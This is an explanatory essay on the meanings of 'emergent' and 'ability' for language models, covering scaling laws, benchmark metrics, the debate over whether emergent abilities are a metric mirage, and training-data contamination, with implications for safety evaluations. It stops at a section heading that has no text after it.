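# What "emergent" and "ability" mean when said of AI systems, and why it matters for safety judgments

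## What the two words meant before, and how language models are tested

In AI research, an *emergent ability* is, roughly, something an AI system can do that nobody directly built into it. Scientists and philosophers had written about emergence for a century before anyone connected it with artificial neural networks, and philosophers have a separate literature on what it takes to be able to do something. AI researchers adopted both words without agreeing on what either one meant.

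This looseness has practical consequences. Before a company releases a model, somebody has to judge what it can do, and that judgment can rest on a sentence such as "the model lacks the ability to write working malware". The writer may mean that the model failed a particular test, or that it would have failed even with reworded questions or added tools. If the model fails a plain request but succeeds after seeing a few worked examples, the sentence is true in the first sense and false in the second. Rogers and Luccioni (2024) argue in *Position*, a critique of common claims about language models, that belief in ill-defined emergent properties feeds the idea that engineers cannot or need not specify where a model is safe to use. As a result, they argue, models may reach the public without compelling evidence of how they perform in public use.

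### How developers build a model

A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values called *parameters*. It scores possible next *tokens*, which are words or fragments of words. After "The capital of France is", a working model gives "Paris" a high score and "cheese" a low one. To produce longer text, software picks a token according to the scores, adds it to the end and runs the network again.

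Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, a university textbook, describe the usual order of work. It begins with *pretraining*. Developers collect text, mostly from the web, clean it and remove duplicates, often ending up with trillions of tokens. The network scores the candidates for the next token, and an algorithm then adjusts the parameters so that the token that really came next gets a higher probability. Over the whole text, training maximises

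Σ log P(uᵢ | uᵢ₋ₖ, …, uᵢ₋₁; Θ)

where uᵢ is the token at position i, k is the number of earlier tokens the network takes into account, and Θ stands for the parameters. Nothing in the formula mentions translation, arithmetic or chess. Whatever a freshly pretrained model can do in those areas is a by-product of predicting text.

*Fine-tuning* continues the training on a smaller, narrower collection, for instance questions paired with good answers, so that the model answers a question instead of continuing it. Developers also tune models to people's preferences. Raters compare outputs, a second network learns to predict their judgments, and training shifts the model towards outputs that this second network scores highly. In mathematics and programming, a checking program can supply the reward, +1 for a correct solution and −1 for a wrong one. Developers have therefore deliberately trained a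 model for many things before they release it, and commercial developers seldom publish the full details.

Users then steer the finished model with a *prompt*, the text they put in. A prompt may give three English words with their French equivalents as examples, then a fourth English word alone. If the model supplies the missing French, it has used the examples without any change to its parameters. Researchers call this *in-context learning* or, when the examples are few, *few-shot learning*. Rogers and Luccioni cite an evaluation of 30 models, all of which were significantly sensitive to the formatting of the prompt and to the choice and number of examples.

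Few people use a network on its own. Van Duijn and colleagues describe an *agentic* language model, one that takes actions, as the network plus a "harness". The harness is the code that composes prompts, calls tools such as a web browser, and stores notes between steps. It is useful to call the network alone a *model* and the network together with its prompts, tools, filters and surrounding software a *system*, because a system can often do things its model cannot.

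Developers also speak of *scale*, which covers the number of parameters (N), the number of training tokens (D) and the amount of computation (C, approximately 6ND arithmetic operations). The three are related to a model's average error in predicting unseen text, its *loss*, in a fairly regular way. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues fitted this curve to more than 400 models:

loss = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

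The first term is the error that no model can remove, since human text is not fully predictable. The other two shrink as the network and its training data grow. For GPT-3, a 2020 model with 175 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, the formula gives a loss of about 2.00. For Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, it gives about 1.94. Chinchilla has fewer parameters but used more training data and computation, so the claim that an ability appears "in larger models" is unclear unless it specifies whether "larger" refers to parameters, data or computation. The formula also doesn't predict which tasks a model with a loss of 1.94 will solve.

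### How a test turns answers into a score

Researchers test language models with *benchmarks*, which are fixed sets of test items with a rule, called the *metric*, for scoring the answers. GSM8K consists of grade-school mathematics problems, and SWE-Bench asks for repairs to real software. Accuracy is the percentage of items answered correctly. Pass@k counts a problem as solved if at least one of k attempts is correct. Perplexity is computed from probabilities instead of finished answers. It is the exponential of the average negative log-probability that the model gave to the correct tokens, so a model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would have a perplexity of 2, and a probability of one quarter would give a perplexity of 4. If a model gets one digit of a sum wrong, an all-or-nothing metric gives no credit, while a metric computed from probabilities can show that the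 model gave the right digit almost as much probability as the wrong one.

A score also depends on the *background conditions*, meaning everything about the test other than the model and the question. These include the wording of the prompt, the randomness in how software picks tokens, and the tools available to the model. Two laboratories can therefore run the same benchmark on the same model and report different scores without either making a mistake.

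Another problem is *contamination*, which occurs when the training data contain test items or close variants of them. Rogers and Luccioni cite a finding that about 30 per cent of the test items in three popular question-answering benchmarks had near-duplicates in the training data. They also recall the press coverage of GPT-4's score on a simulated bar exam, reportedly in the top tenth of test takers. Another researcher soon questioned that score, citing improper evaluation and possible contamination. Many benchmark makers now keep some of their items private, which helps against copying, but the training data may still happen to contain something very similar.

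### Emergence in physics and philosophy

Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, trace the term "emergent" to George Henry Lewes, who wrote about stages of evolution in 1877, and its wide recognition to *More Is Different*, an article by the physicist Anderson (1972). Anderson accepts that all matter obeys the same few fundamental laws, but argues that it does not follow that someone who knew those laws could reconstruct the universe from them. He writes that "at each level of complexity entirely new properties appear", so a large collection of particles does not behave like a few particles multiplied. He considers studying these properties as fundamental as studying the particles.

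Anderson's example starts with ammonia, a molecule shaped like a small pyramid with a nitrogen atom at the tip. Quantum mechanics lets the nitrogen pass through the base, turning the pyramid inside out some thirty billion times a second, so the molecule has no lasting orientation. Hydrogen phosphide, which is twice as heavy, flips at a tenth of that rate. A sugar molecule of about forty atoms never flips, and those made by living organisms all spiral in the same direction. The same laws govern all three molecules, yet a fixed handedness exists only in the largest. Knowing the laws may also do little to explain how matter behaves. Physicists had every law they needed to explain superconductivity, the loss of electrical resistance in some cold materials, thirty years before anyone did so.

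Anderson held that the changes between such states are mathematically sharp only in the limit of an infinitely large system. Many people nevertheless now include sharpness in what they mean by emergence, along with unpredictability. McKenzie (2025), in *Emergence*, a review covering fields from physics to sociology, treats novelty as the one defining feature. For example, a piece of gold is shiny, but a gold atom is not. Discontinuity and unpredictability often accompany novelty, but McKenzie finds that nobody has established whether they are necessary or sufficient for it.

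The tornado is a stock philosophical example of emergence. It depends at every moment on the dust and debris that compose it, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emergent Properties* notes, but we can understand a good deal about how tornadoes behave without particle physics. Bedau's *Weak Emergence* (1997) draws two hallmarks from such cases: underlying processes generate the emergent phenomenon, and the phenomenon is somehow autonomous from them. These hallmarks are in tension, and accounts of emergence differ mainly in how they reconcile them.

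On the least demanding account, a property is emergent if the whole has it and its parts could not have it. Bedau calls this nominal emergence in *Downward Causation and the Autonomy of Weak Emergence*. The transparency of a cup of water qualifies, because a single molecule is not transparent. So does the shape of a circle, because points have no shape, even though anyone who knows that all the points lie equally far from a centre can derive the circle at once. Most people who call something emergent mean more than this.

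Strong emergence is a much more demanding concept. *Varieties of Emergence* (Chalmers 2002) defines a phenomenon as strongly emergent if truths about it cannot be deduced, even in principle, from truths about the lower level. Chalmers thinks there is exactly one clear case, consciousness. Bedau uses a related definition, in which the whole has causal powers that the powers of its parts do not explain. He finds the idea "uncomfortably like magic" and sees no use for it in science.

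*Weak* emergence lies in between. Bedau defines a large-scale state of a system as weakly emergent if it can be derived from the rules for the parts and the external conditions, but only by simulation. He illustrates this with John Conway's Game of Life. On a grid of cells, a dead cell with exactly three live neighbours comes alive, and a live cell with fewer than two or more than three dies. One five-cell pattern, the R pentomino, spreads irregularly and throws off debris in all directions. Bedau knew of no way to find out whether it would grow for ever except by running the game.

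Chalmers also counts patterns in such games as weakly emergent, but because they are unexpected given the rules. The two definitions give different results for the glider, a pattern of five cells that moves one square diagonally every four steps although no rule mentions movement. The glider surprises people, so it meets Chalmers's definition. But once someone has worked through a single cycle, they can predict the glider's whole future on an empty grid without further simulation, so it is a poor example by Bedau's test. Surprise also depends on the observer, and an older note that Chalmers appended to the paper describes emergence as "a psychological property". Bedau's condition would hold even for a calculator of unlimited speed, because it would still have to go through the steps.

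As early as 1982, John Hopfield, whom Berti and colleagues quote, proposed that useful computation can arise in neural networks as a collective property of many simple units. A language model's output follows by ordinary arithmetic from its parameters, its input and some random draws, so its answers are not strongly emergent in Chalmers's sense. They are nominally emergent in a trivial way, since no single parameter can translate a sentence. Rogers and Luccioni allow that something like the philosophers' notion does apply, because nobody can at present explain what a large model encodes by pointing to its parameters. They add that the same is true of most neural networks, including a simple one that sorts texts by sentiment. "Emergent" therefore needs a narrower meaning if it is to describe anything special about large models.

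### Ability, competence and performance

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) defines an ability as a power that relates an agent to an action. A glass's fragility is a mere disposition because a glass is not an agent. Speaking French is an ability, but understanding French is not, because understanding is not normally an action. Under this definition, a language model can have abilities only if it is an agent. AI researchers usually use the word without settling that question, but several of the philosophers' further distinctions are still useful to them.

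A trained tennis player standing at the service line with a ball and racquet has the *specific* ability to serve. Without a racquet or a court, the same player has only the *general* ability. A model that could repair a faulty program but has no access to the files is in a similar position. Tests that withhold the files will record a real failure, but that failure is a poor basis for predicting what the model will do when a customer connects them.

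Someone who rolls a six with a fair die was able to roll a six in a *simple* sense. An *intentional* ability requires some control over the result, though how much is disputed. The problem of telling the two apart arises constantly in multiple-choice tests, since blind guessing among four options succeeds a quarter of the time.

*Narrow* abilities depend only on internal makeup, while *wide* abilities also depend on surroundings. Two exact copies of a network therefore have the same narrow abilities, but if one is connected to a search engine, their wide abilities differ. A benchmark run on the bare network comes closer to measuring narrow abilities, although the public receives a whole system. The encyclopedia also distinguishes *global* from *local* abilities, as a matter of degree. A player who can serve only on a well-kept court in still air has a local ability, as does a model that can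 do long division only when the prompt is laid out in one particular way.

Cognitive scientists use a distinction that the linguist Noam Chomsky drew in 1965 between *competence*, the underlying capacity, and *performance*, how that capacity shows on a particular occasion under the constraints that apply. Firestone argued in 2020 that comparisons between humans and machines should respect this distinction. Van Duijn and colleagues explain why with the false-belief test, a standard task in child psychology. Maxi puts chocolate in one cupboard, somebody moves it while he is away, and the child has to say where Maxi will look for it. A child may fail because the wording of the question is confusing. A model without fine-tuning may fail because it does not answer in the required format, even though it gives the correct continuation a higher probability than the wrong one. The comparison can also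 be uneven when human participants get instructions and practice trials and the model gets only the question.

The distinction protects against dismissing a capacity too quickly, but it also lets anyone explain away a failure as a matter of performance. Without independent evidence of the competence, such as those probabilities, the claim that it exists becomes very hard to refute. A model may also pass the false-belief test without having the competence, because the test and its answer were in the training data or because a superficial cue gives the answer away.

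### How AI researchers use the words

Little of this older precision carried over. Berti and colleagues, who set rival definitions of emergence side by side, report that the field has no consensus on one. De Wynter (2025), in *Awes, Laws, and Flaws From Today’s LLM Research*, a review of more than 2,000 research works from 2020 to 2024, lists claims of emergent behaviour among the arguments at the centre of controversy. Rogers and Luccioni distinguish at least four uses of "emergent properties", and Berti and colleagues add two more. An emergent property or ability may be one that is:

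- absent in smaller models and present in larger ones, as Wei and colleagues defined it in 2022 (the *scale* sense);
- absent in smaller models and present in larger ones, with a change that is also sudden and unpredictable (a stricter version of the scale sense);
- shown by a model although nobody explicitly trained it to show this (the *untrained* sense);
- learned from the pretraining data, which Rogers and Luccioni describe as the opposite of the untrained sense;
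- dependent on a new internal structure that allows a simpler description which still predicts behaviour, as Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell proposed in 2025 (the *organisation* sense);
- a case of in-context learning, an equation that Berti and colleagues attribute to a tacit consensus in the media.

The same phenomenon can be called emergent in several of these senses. GPT-3 could handle new tasks from a few examples in the prompt (in-context learning), and Bommasani and colleagues called this emergent in 2021 because nobody had specifically trained for it or anticipated it. Van Duijn and colleagues write that in-context learning "emerges" in models beyond a certain size. The last usage in the list defines emergence as in-context learning. All three descriptions might be true of GPT-3, but the first requires a record of what the developers trained for, the second requires a comparison across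 model sizes, and the third requires no evidence beyond the definition.

"Ability" fares no better. Rogers and Luccioni find that researchers use it interchangeably with "property", and that its main addition is a suggestion of something human. What Wei and colleagues counted as abilities seem to them to be tasks, on the assumption that the tasks have *construct validity*, meaning that each test measures the trait it is said to measure. "Capability", the usual word in company and government documents, serves as a synonym. In practice a statement that a model has an ability to do something may mean that:

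- it scored well on a particular benchmark;
- it would succeed under the right conditions, a relative of the philosophers' proposal that to be able to do a thing is to do it if one tries;
- it has a lasting trait that lies behind its scores on many tests and explains them.

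## "Emergent" as absent in small models and present in large ones

The use of "emergent" to mean absent in smaller models and present in larger ones comes from *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022). They measure scale mainly by the amount of computation used in training and the number of parameters. They conclude that nobody could have predicted such an ability by simply extrapolating the scores of smaller models.

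The definition leaves open how to tell whether an ability is present. Wei and colleagues therefore count an ability on a few-shot task as emergent if models perform at chance up to a certain scale and well above chance beyond it. Chance is 25 per cent on a multiple-choice test with four options, and practically zero when the model has to write out a number.

### Abilities that appear with scale

Three-digit addition is the best-known example. OpenAI trained GPT-3 in eight sizes, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, using the same number of training tokens for each. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) reports that models with fewer than 6 billion parameters got less than 1 per cent of the sums right, while the 13-billion model got 8 per cent and the 175-billion model 80 per cent. Loss falls predictably as models grow, but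 the smaller models' scores alone gave no reason to expect the largest model's score. Ganguli and colleagues compare this to the weather, where a particular day is harder to predict than a seasonal average. A single task is similarly a tiny part of what a model does.

The pattern seen in arithmetic also appears on MMLU, a multiple-choice examination in 57 subjects. In three model families, models of about 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing, while models of 70 to 280 billion did far better. Some prompting techniques follow the same pattern. *Chain-of-thought* prompting, which gets a model to write out intermediate steps before its answer, beat plain prompting only in models of roughly 100 billion parameters.

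Results on the Word in Context benchmark, a test of word meaning, are perhaps the best argument against assuming that larger models will fail where smaller ones did. The largest GPT-3 and Chinchilla models scored no better than chance on it with one example in the prompt. Because scores had stayed flat as models grew, GPT-3's developers suspected that the network's design or training objective was the problem, and suggested training a model of similar size with a different design. PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, later scored above chance without that change, so more scale was enough.

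The one-sentence definition doesn't require a sudden change, but Wei and colleagues describe the typical curve as a *phase transition*. Later writers have added suddenness to the definition. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models*, for example, defines emergent abilities as ones that "appear suddenly" once size or computation passes a threshold. The best-known criticism concerns this stricter claim.

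### How steady improvement can look like a jump

In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that a family of models can improve steadily while its test scores leap, because of the way the metric turns answers into scores. Suppose that the loss per token on some task, ℓ, falls smoothly as the number of parameters N grows:

ℓ(N) = (N / c)^α

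where c is a positive constant and α is negative. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct token, so that probability is

p = e^(−ℓ)

which climbs smoothly towards 1. Now suppose that an answer has L tokens and earns credit only if all of them are right. If mistakes at different positions are independent, the probability of an exact match is

p × p × … × p = p^L

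A metric that counts the wrong tokens behaves differently. Its expected value is about L(1 − p), which falls in a straight line as p rises. For an answer of five tokens, the two metrics compare as follows:

| Loss per token | Probability that a token is right (p) | Exact match (p⁵) | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.69 | 0.50 | 3% | 2.5 |
| 0.22 | 0.80 | 33% | 1.0 |
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 77% | 0.25 |

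From the first row to the last, p does not quite double, but the exact-match score grows 25-fold. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that the independence assumption is false, but they find that the resulting curves look much like the published ones.

We can also use the formula in reverse to estimate accuracy on each digit. If we treat a three-digit sum as three independent digits, GPT-3's scores of 1, 8 and 80 per cent correspond to getting a single digit right about 22, 43 and 93 per cent of the time. Most of the apparent flatness at the beginning disappears. The last step, from 43 to 93 per cent, is still large, but it also covers a thirteenfold increase in parameters.

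Small tests exaggerate the effect. A model that gets each of five digits right a quarter of the time will produce a perfect answer about once in a thousand attempts. That is about a hundred times the rate for random digits, yet on a test of 100 questions the model will most likely score zero.

### Rescoring the same answers

Schaeffer and colleagues first tested this explanation on arithmetic. They gave GPT-3 models of different sizes two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition problems, with two worked examples in each prompt. Under exact match, scores for answers of four or five digits jumped at larger model sizes. When they counted wrong tokens in the same answers instead, performance improved smoothly with size. They then generated more questions, and every model, including the smallest, did better than chance even under exact match.

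They then analysed BIG-Bench, which has over 200 tasks contributed by many researchers. For each combination of task, metric and model family, they divided the total change in performance by the typical change from one model size to the next, so that a single large jump gives a high value. At most 5 of the 39 metrics showed possible emergence. Exact match and multiple-choice grade accounted for more than 92 per cent of the cases in a list of emergent abilities that Wei had compiled by hand. Multiple-choice grade is 1 if the model's most probable option is correct and 0 otherwise.

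That concentration would mean little if testers used those two metrics for most tasks anyway. Rescoring is a more direct test, and Schaeffer and colleagues could do it for Google's LaMDA models, whose outputs were public. They took multiple-choice tasks on which LaMDA's scores had jumped and rescored them with the *Brier score*, and the jumps disappeared. This metric adds up the squared differences between the probability the model gives each option and the ideal value, which is 1 for the correct option and 0 for the others.

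Finally, the researchers produced the effect in image models, where they knew of no earlier reports of it. Small networks that compress and reconstruct photographs made steadily smaller errors as the networks grew. When they instead counted the images with an error below a fixed cutoff, an ability to reconstruct images seemed to appear abruptly. They got a similar curve from classifiers of handwritten characters by giving credit only when a model classified every image in a set correctly.

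The image experiments show that a metric can create a jump, but not that a metric created the jump in any particular language-model result. Schaeffer and colleagues claim that some reported emergent abilities appear to be mirages, not that language models cannot have emergent abilities.

### Whether partial credit measures the ability

Someone who asks a chatbot for 15 + 23 wants 38. In the blog post *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, Wei grants that 37 may be closer than −2.591, but he sees little use in giving it partial credit and thinks any rule for doing so would be arbitrary. For many tasks, people ultimately care about exact match, so a jump in exact match is a real change in what the model is good for. This is compatible with the table above. A calculator that gets 95 per cent of its digits right is far more useful than one that gets half of them right, and the p⁵ column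 reflects that better than the count of wrong tokens does.

A smooth metric would still be useful if it helped predict the jumpy one. In 2022, Wei and colleagues found that on six emergent BIG-Bench tasks, loss improved even among small models whose accuracy was near chance, but they could not use it to predict the scale at which accuracy would rise. Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, objected in Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* that the mirage argument does not explain how to predict when, or on which metrics, a model's scores will improve abruptly. Making a prediction with the formula p^L requires already knowing how p will grow on that task.

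Wei also denies that softer metrics remove every jump. On three BIG-Bench tasks that require a written answer, metrics with partial credit rose at the same scale as exact match. But partial credit does not guarantee a smooth metric. Those metrics included BLEU and ROUGE, which measure how far an answer overlaps with a reference text, and simulations by Schaeffer and colleagues show both dropping steeply when the error rate per token rises only from 5 to 10 per cent. Wei's other example, a task of transliterating from the phonetic alphabet, is harder to attribute to the choice of metric because the loss itself has a large kink.

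Another objection is that researchers tested too few model sizes to tell a jump from a gradual rise. GPT-3 has no size between 13 and 175 billion parameters, and Gopher, a DeepMind family, has none between 7 and 280 billion. A line between two points that far apart will look steep whatever happens in between. Wei concedes that a model with 1,000,001 parameters will hardly do better than one with a million, and that a dense enough series of models might show a smooth rise. Even so, performance would stay flat up to some size and then start to climb, so extrapolating from the flat part would still mispredict how larger models perform.

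The objection is weaker against LaMDA, which comes in 13 sizes. Its arithmetic scores stayed close to zero across several orders of magnitude of computation, then rose at 68 billion parameters. The next smaller model has 29 billion. But the larger model was also trained on more than twice as many tokens, with about five times the computation, so the step between them is still large. The evidence that performance improves smoothly has the same weakness, because Schaeffer and colleagues had public access to only four GPT-3 models, none between 6.7 and 175 billion parameters.

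### Thresholds in training loss

A model's size is a poor guide to what it has learned. Wei and colleagues list 14 BIG-Bench tasks on which GPT-3 (175 billion parameters) and LaMDA (137 billion) scored near chance, while a PaLM model with 62 billion did better. They suggest that PaLM may have had better training data or a better design. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) therefore uses pretraining loss instead of size. Pretraining loss measures how poorly a model predicts its training text.

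"Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective" reports training more than 30 models of between 300 million and 32 billion parameters on the same mixture of English and Chinese text and testing them on 12 benchmarks. It also reports scores for the three main models at regular intervals during training. Models with the same loss had about the same scores, whether they were large models early in training or small ones that had seen more text. On eight benchmarks, performance improved from the start as loss fell. On the other four, it stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2 and then climbed. These four were MMLU, a similar Chinese examination called C-Eval, and the GSM8K mathematics problems in English and in Chinese.

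An earlier study, *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* (2022), found something similar on six BIG-Bench tasks, where performance improved greatly once perplexity fell below 8. A perplexity of 8 corresponds to a loss of about 2.1, although losses on different texts are not strictly comparable.

Du and colleagues propose to call an ability emergent if models with higher pretraining loss lack it and models with lower loss have it. This removes the ambiguity in "larger", since parameters, data and computation all affect the loss. The definition also requires only a threshold, not a sudden jump in scores. In their results, scores rise gradually once the loss falls below 2.2.

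The bend also appeared with another metric on MMLU and C-Eval, where the probability that models gave to the correct option started to improve only below the threshold. The Brier score fell earlier, but Du and colleagues warn that a lower score does not always mean a model has become better at the task. On a question with four options, a model that puts all its confidence in one option at random has an average Brier score of 1.5, while a model that gives each option a quarter has 0.75, though neither prediction contains any information about the answer. A family of models could therefore improve smoothly from 1.5 to 0.75 just by becoming less overconfident.

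This weakens the LaMDA result, in which jumps vanished under the Brier score. Wei and colleagues found that on three multiple-choice tasks, LaMDA's loss fell for both the right and the wrong options, because larger models gave less extreme probabilities. The two losses diverged only at the scale where accuracy rose. On those tasks, the smooth curve did measure a change in the models, but among the smaller ones that change was not a growing ability to pick the right answer.

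### Training runs that differ only by chance

Most of these curves show only one model at each size. Training involves arbitrary choices, such as the starting values of the parameters and the order of the data, which developers fix with a number called the *random seed*. Zhao, Qin and colleagues trained small networks hundreds of times with different seeds to see how much those choices matter (*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, 2025).

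In one experiment, researchers trained 200 networks at each size to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, some networks could add the longer numbers and others largely failed, with few in between. The share that succeeded rose gradually with network size. A researcher who had trained only one network per size could have seen either a smooth curve or a sudden jump, depending on the random seeds.

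Suppose, for example, that a successful run scores 90 per cent and a failed one scores 0, and that the chance of success at four increasing model sizes is 30, 45, 60 and 75 per cent. The average score rises steadily, from 27 to about 41, 54 and 68 per cent, but the most common score jumps from 0 to 90 per cent between the second size and the third.

Zhao and colleagues checked whether exact match had created the two clusters by replacing it with a continuous measure, the largest loss on any single token in the answer. The clusters remained, and each network had either learned the general method or not. This contradicts the view that every breakthrough will look gradual under a better metric. Some runs also succeeded at sizes well below the one where success became typical, which undermines the idea that an ability becomes available at one particular size.

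Training a large language model hundreds of times would cost too much, so for a more realistic test the researchers took a finished model with half a billion parameters, reset its last layers to random values and retrained it 80 times on a mixture of news and MMLU questions. When MMLU made up 5 per cent of the mixture, most models scored near zero, below chance, because they did not produce valid multiple-choice answers. At 10 per cent they split into one group near zero and another at or above 25 per cent. Above 20 per cent, all 80 scored around or above chance. A model three times as large did not split at 10 per cent. These experiments show that chance can produce a jump in small or partly retrained models. Whether it contributed to GPT-3's jump in performance on addition problems is unknown, since nobody has trained the 175-billion-parameter model repeatedly.

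### Newer tests of sharpness

Later results are mixed. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, also found abrupt changes whose timing varied with the seed, and traced them to changes in which earlier tokens a model draws on. The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes a rapid rise during ordinary development work. A model with 1.9 billion parameters stayed around 26 per cent on MMLU and 27 per cent on C-Eval for its first trillion training tokens, then rose to about 33 and 36 per cent over the next 200 billion, with no change in the mix of data. The developers cannot yet explain the rise. It occurred on two of the benchmarks where Du and colleagues had found a threshold, but in a single training run.

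Some limits on small networks are sharp for a mathematical reason. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval task that a network can solve at a given difficulty only if it has a minimum number of layers, and presents this as a strong counterargument to the mirage view. In the addition experiment too, successful runs appeared abruptly once the networks had three layers. Both results show that an ability can be truly absent in small networks, but they don't show that a limit of this kind causes the jumps in models with billions of parameters.

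Progress looks much smoother across many models than in individual ones. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) covers about 7,000 versions of models from 2022 to 2026 on six benchmarks. It uses a smooth S-shaped curve to estimate the score that the best models reach with a given amount of pretraining computation. Any curve of this shape is smooth, so the fit alone is little evidence that progress is smooth. But on four of the six benchmarks, curves fitted to earlier models also held for later ones, with an error below 2 per cent in the share of models that should fall under the curve. In mathematics, the best scores kept moving beyond the earlier curve. A boundary drawn through the best of thousands of models can be predictable even if individual models jump, because it averages out random differences between training runs.

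### What "absent" takes for granted

Each point on these curves comes from testing a model with a particular prompt, metric and number of questions. To say that an ability is absent at that point, we have to decide which of these may change. For example, the small GPT-3 models seemed unable to add on the original arithmetic tests, but they did better than chance when tested with more questions. If "present" means better than chance, they had the ability all along and it was never emergent, but they lacked it if "present" means reliable enough to use.

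Prompts can make as much difference as size. *A survey on GPT-3* (2022) reports that the 175-billion-parameter model got 34.2 per cent of three-digit additions right without worked examples and 80.4 per cent with them. On four-digit additions, its score rose from 4 per cent to 25.5 per cent. A tester who gave no examples might have recorded four-digit addition as practically absent from a model that could do a quarter of the sums. Similarly, Du and colleagues recall that researchers thought GSM8K problems were impossible for pretrained language models before chain-of-thought prompting.

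Further training also moves the threshold. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024) reports that models fine-tuned on GSM8K or MMLU began to beat chance at a higher pretraining loss than models given few-shot prompts, which means that weaker models could do so. More fine-tuning data moved the threshold further. The study uses this pattern to predict where the threshold will lie for models without fine-tuning, which partly provides the prediction that Wei had found missing.

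A critic could reply that fine-tuning gives the model a new ability rather than revealing an old one. The scaling curves cannot settle this, because the answer depends on what counts as an ability. If having an ability means scoring well on a particular benchmark under a particular prompt, the curves measure it directly. If it means that the model would succeed under suitable conditions, a low score shows that the ability is absent only once testers have tried a reasonable range of conditions, and someone has to decide whether those include extra training. Wei and colleagues' list of emergent abilities includes both three-digit addition and subtraction, which GPT-3 acquires at 13 billion parameters, and eight-digit addition, which LaMDA models fine-tuned to write out their intermediate steps acquire at 40 million.

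## "Emergent" as not trained for

GPT-3's developers trained it to predict text and did not set out to teach it three-digit addition, yet it could do it. Many people would call that ability emergent for this reason alone, even if the smallest GPT-3 model had added as well as the largest. Scaling curves cannot settle whether an ability is emergent in this *untrained* sense, because that depends on what the developers intended and what their training data contained, and outsiders can seldom check either.

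### Abilities that nobody designed

*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson et al., 2021) defines emergence as behaviour that is "implicitly induced rather than explicitly constructed". It describes the history of AI as steps in which engineers specify less and training supplies more. Programmers once wrote out how to do a task. With machine learning, which took off in the 1990s, an algorithm worked out the procedure from examples, though for hard tasks experts still chose which features of a text or picture it should use. With deep learning, from about 2010, the features were learned as well. With GPT-3, even the ability to take on a new task from a prompt came from training.

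An explainer from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, extends this idea and argues that every ability of a neural network is emergent. People can explain a car by its parts because it was designed that way, but they design only the basic structure and training algorithm of a neural network. The parameters start as random numbers, and nobody enters the fact that apples grow on trees or the rule that "bring" needs an object.

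On this view, "emergent" distinguishes neural networks from hand-built software but doesn't distinguish a network's abilities from one another. Suppose engineers train a network only on French sentences paired with English translations. Its ability to translate is emergent by CSET's standard, since nobody wrote the rules of translation. But the engineers trained it to translate, so the ability would not be emergent by the narrower standard that Bommasani and colleagues apply to GPT-3's in-context learning, which nobody had trained for or expected.

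CSET's broad sense still matters for safety. If developers discover what a model can do only by testing it after training, they can miss any ability that nobody thought to test for. Bommasani and colleagues add that developers adapt the same few models for many products, so an unnoticed flaw in one model may pass to every product built on it.

### Missing from the data, or unknown to the developers

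Rogers and Luccioni argue that the narrower standard has two readings and that neither supports the usual claims. On the first reading, a property is emergent if the training data contained nothing from which the model could have learned it. On the second, it is emergent even if the data did contain such material, as long as the developers didn't know about it.

Rogers and Luccioni illustrate the second reading with chess. ChatGPT could produce plausible-looking chess moves, though many were illegal. The web contains a vast number of chess transcripts, so a model that learns to predict web text can be expected to continue them. On this reading, chess would count as emergent if nobody at OpenAI had noticed the transcripts, and would stop counting as emergent once somebody did, even though the model had not changed. Training would then be, in their words, "a very expensive method to discover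 what data exists on the Web". A company that examined its data less carefully could also count more of its model's properties as emergent.

The first reading is a claim about the model, but proving it requires showing that the model was not trained for the property. Outsiders cannot show this for a commercial model whose training data is undisclosed. Even for models with open data, Rogers and Luccioni knew of no method to determine how the evidence in the training text relates to a particular output. They conclude that nobody has shown any property to be emergent in this sense. Rogers notes in *A Sanity Check on Emergent Properties* (2024) that people nevertheless sometimes present such properties as a threat to humanity's existence.

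Some evidence suggests instead that abilities called emergent come from the training data. Rogers and Luccioni cite findings that ChatGPT and GPT-4 did better on older benchmarks than on newly released ones, and that their performance depended on how probable the answer's wording was in web text. Even in-context learning, Bommasani and colleagues' own example, may come from the data. Experiments by Chan and colleagues in 2022 suggest that networks acquire it only if their training sequences are similar in structure to the test sequences.

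The argument also affects the scale sense of "emergent". If a small and a large model both train on material similar to a test, the large one should do better because it has more capacity to learn that material. An ability that only large models have may therefore still come from such material in their training data.

### Why a new test may not be new

Newly written test questions may still closely resemble the training data. If a tester rewrites the story of Maxi's chocolate so that Anna loses her keys, a search for exact matches will find nothing, even though the training data may contain hundreds of stories with the same plot. Training data can also include text that was never public. Rogers and Luccioni point out that thousands of researchers had submitted their hardest test cases to GPT-3 through OpenAI's API, and that the company used such submissions for training by default until spring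 2023.

Their most striking example is a 2023 study of GPT-4 by Bubeck and colleagues, who wrote new tests of theory of mind, the capacity to work out what other people believe or want. They checked the tests against public web data, tried variations, and concluded that GPT-4 had a very advanced theory of mind. At least two later studies reached the opposite conclusion. The disagreement shows that writing new questions was not enough to establish whether GPT-4 has theory of mind, though it does not prove that Bubeck's tests were contaminated.

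### How far a model goes beyond its data

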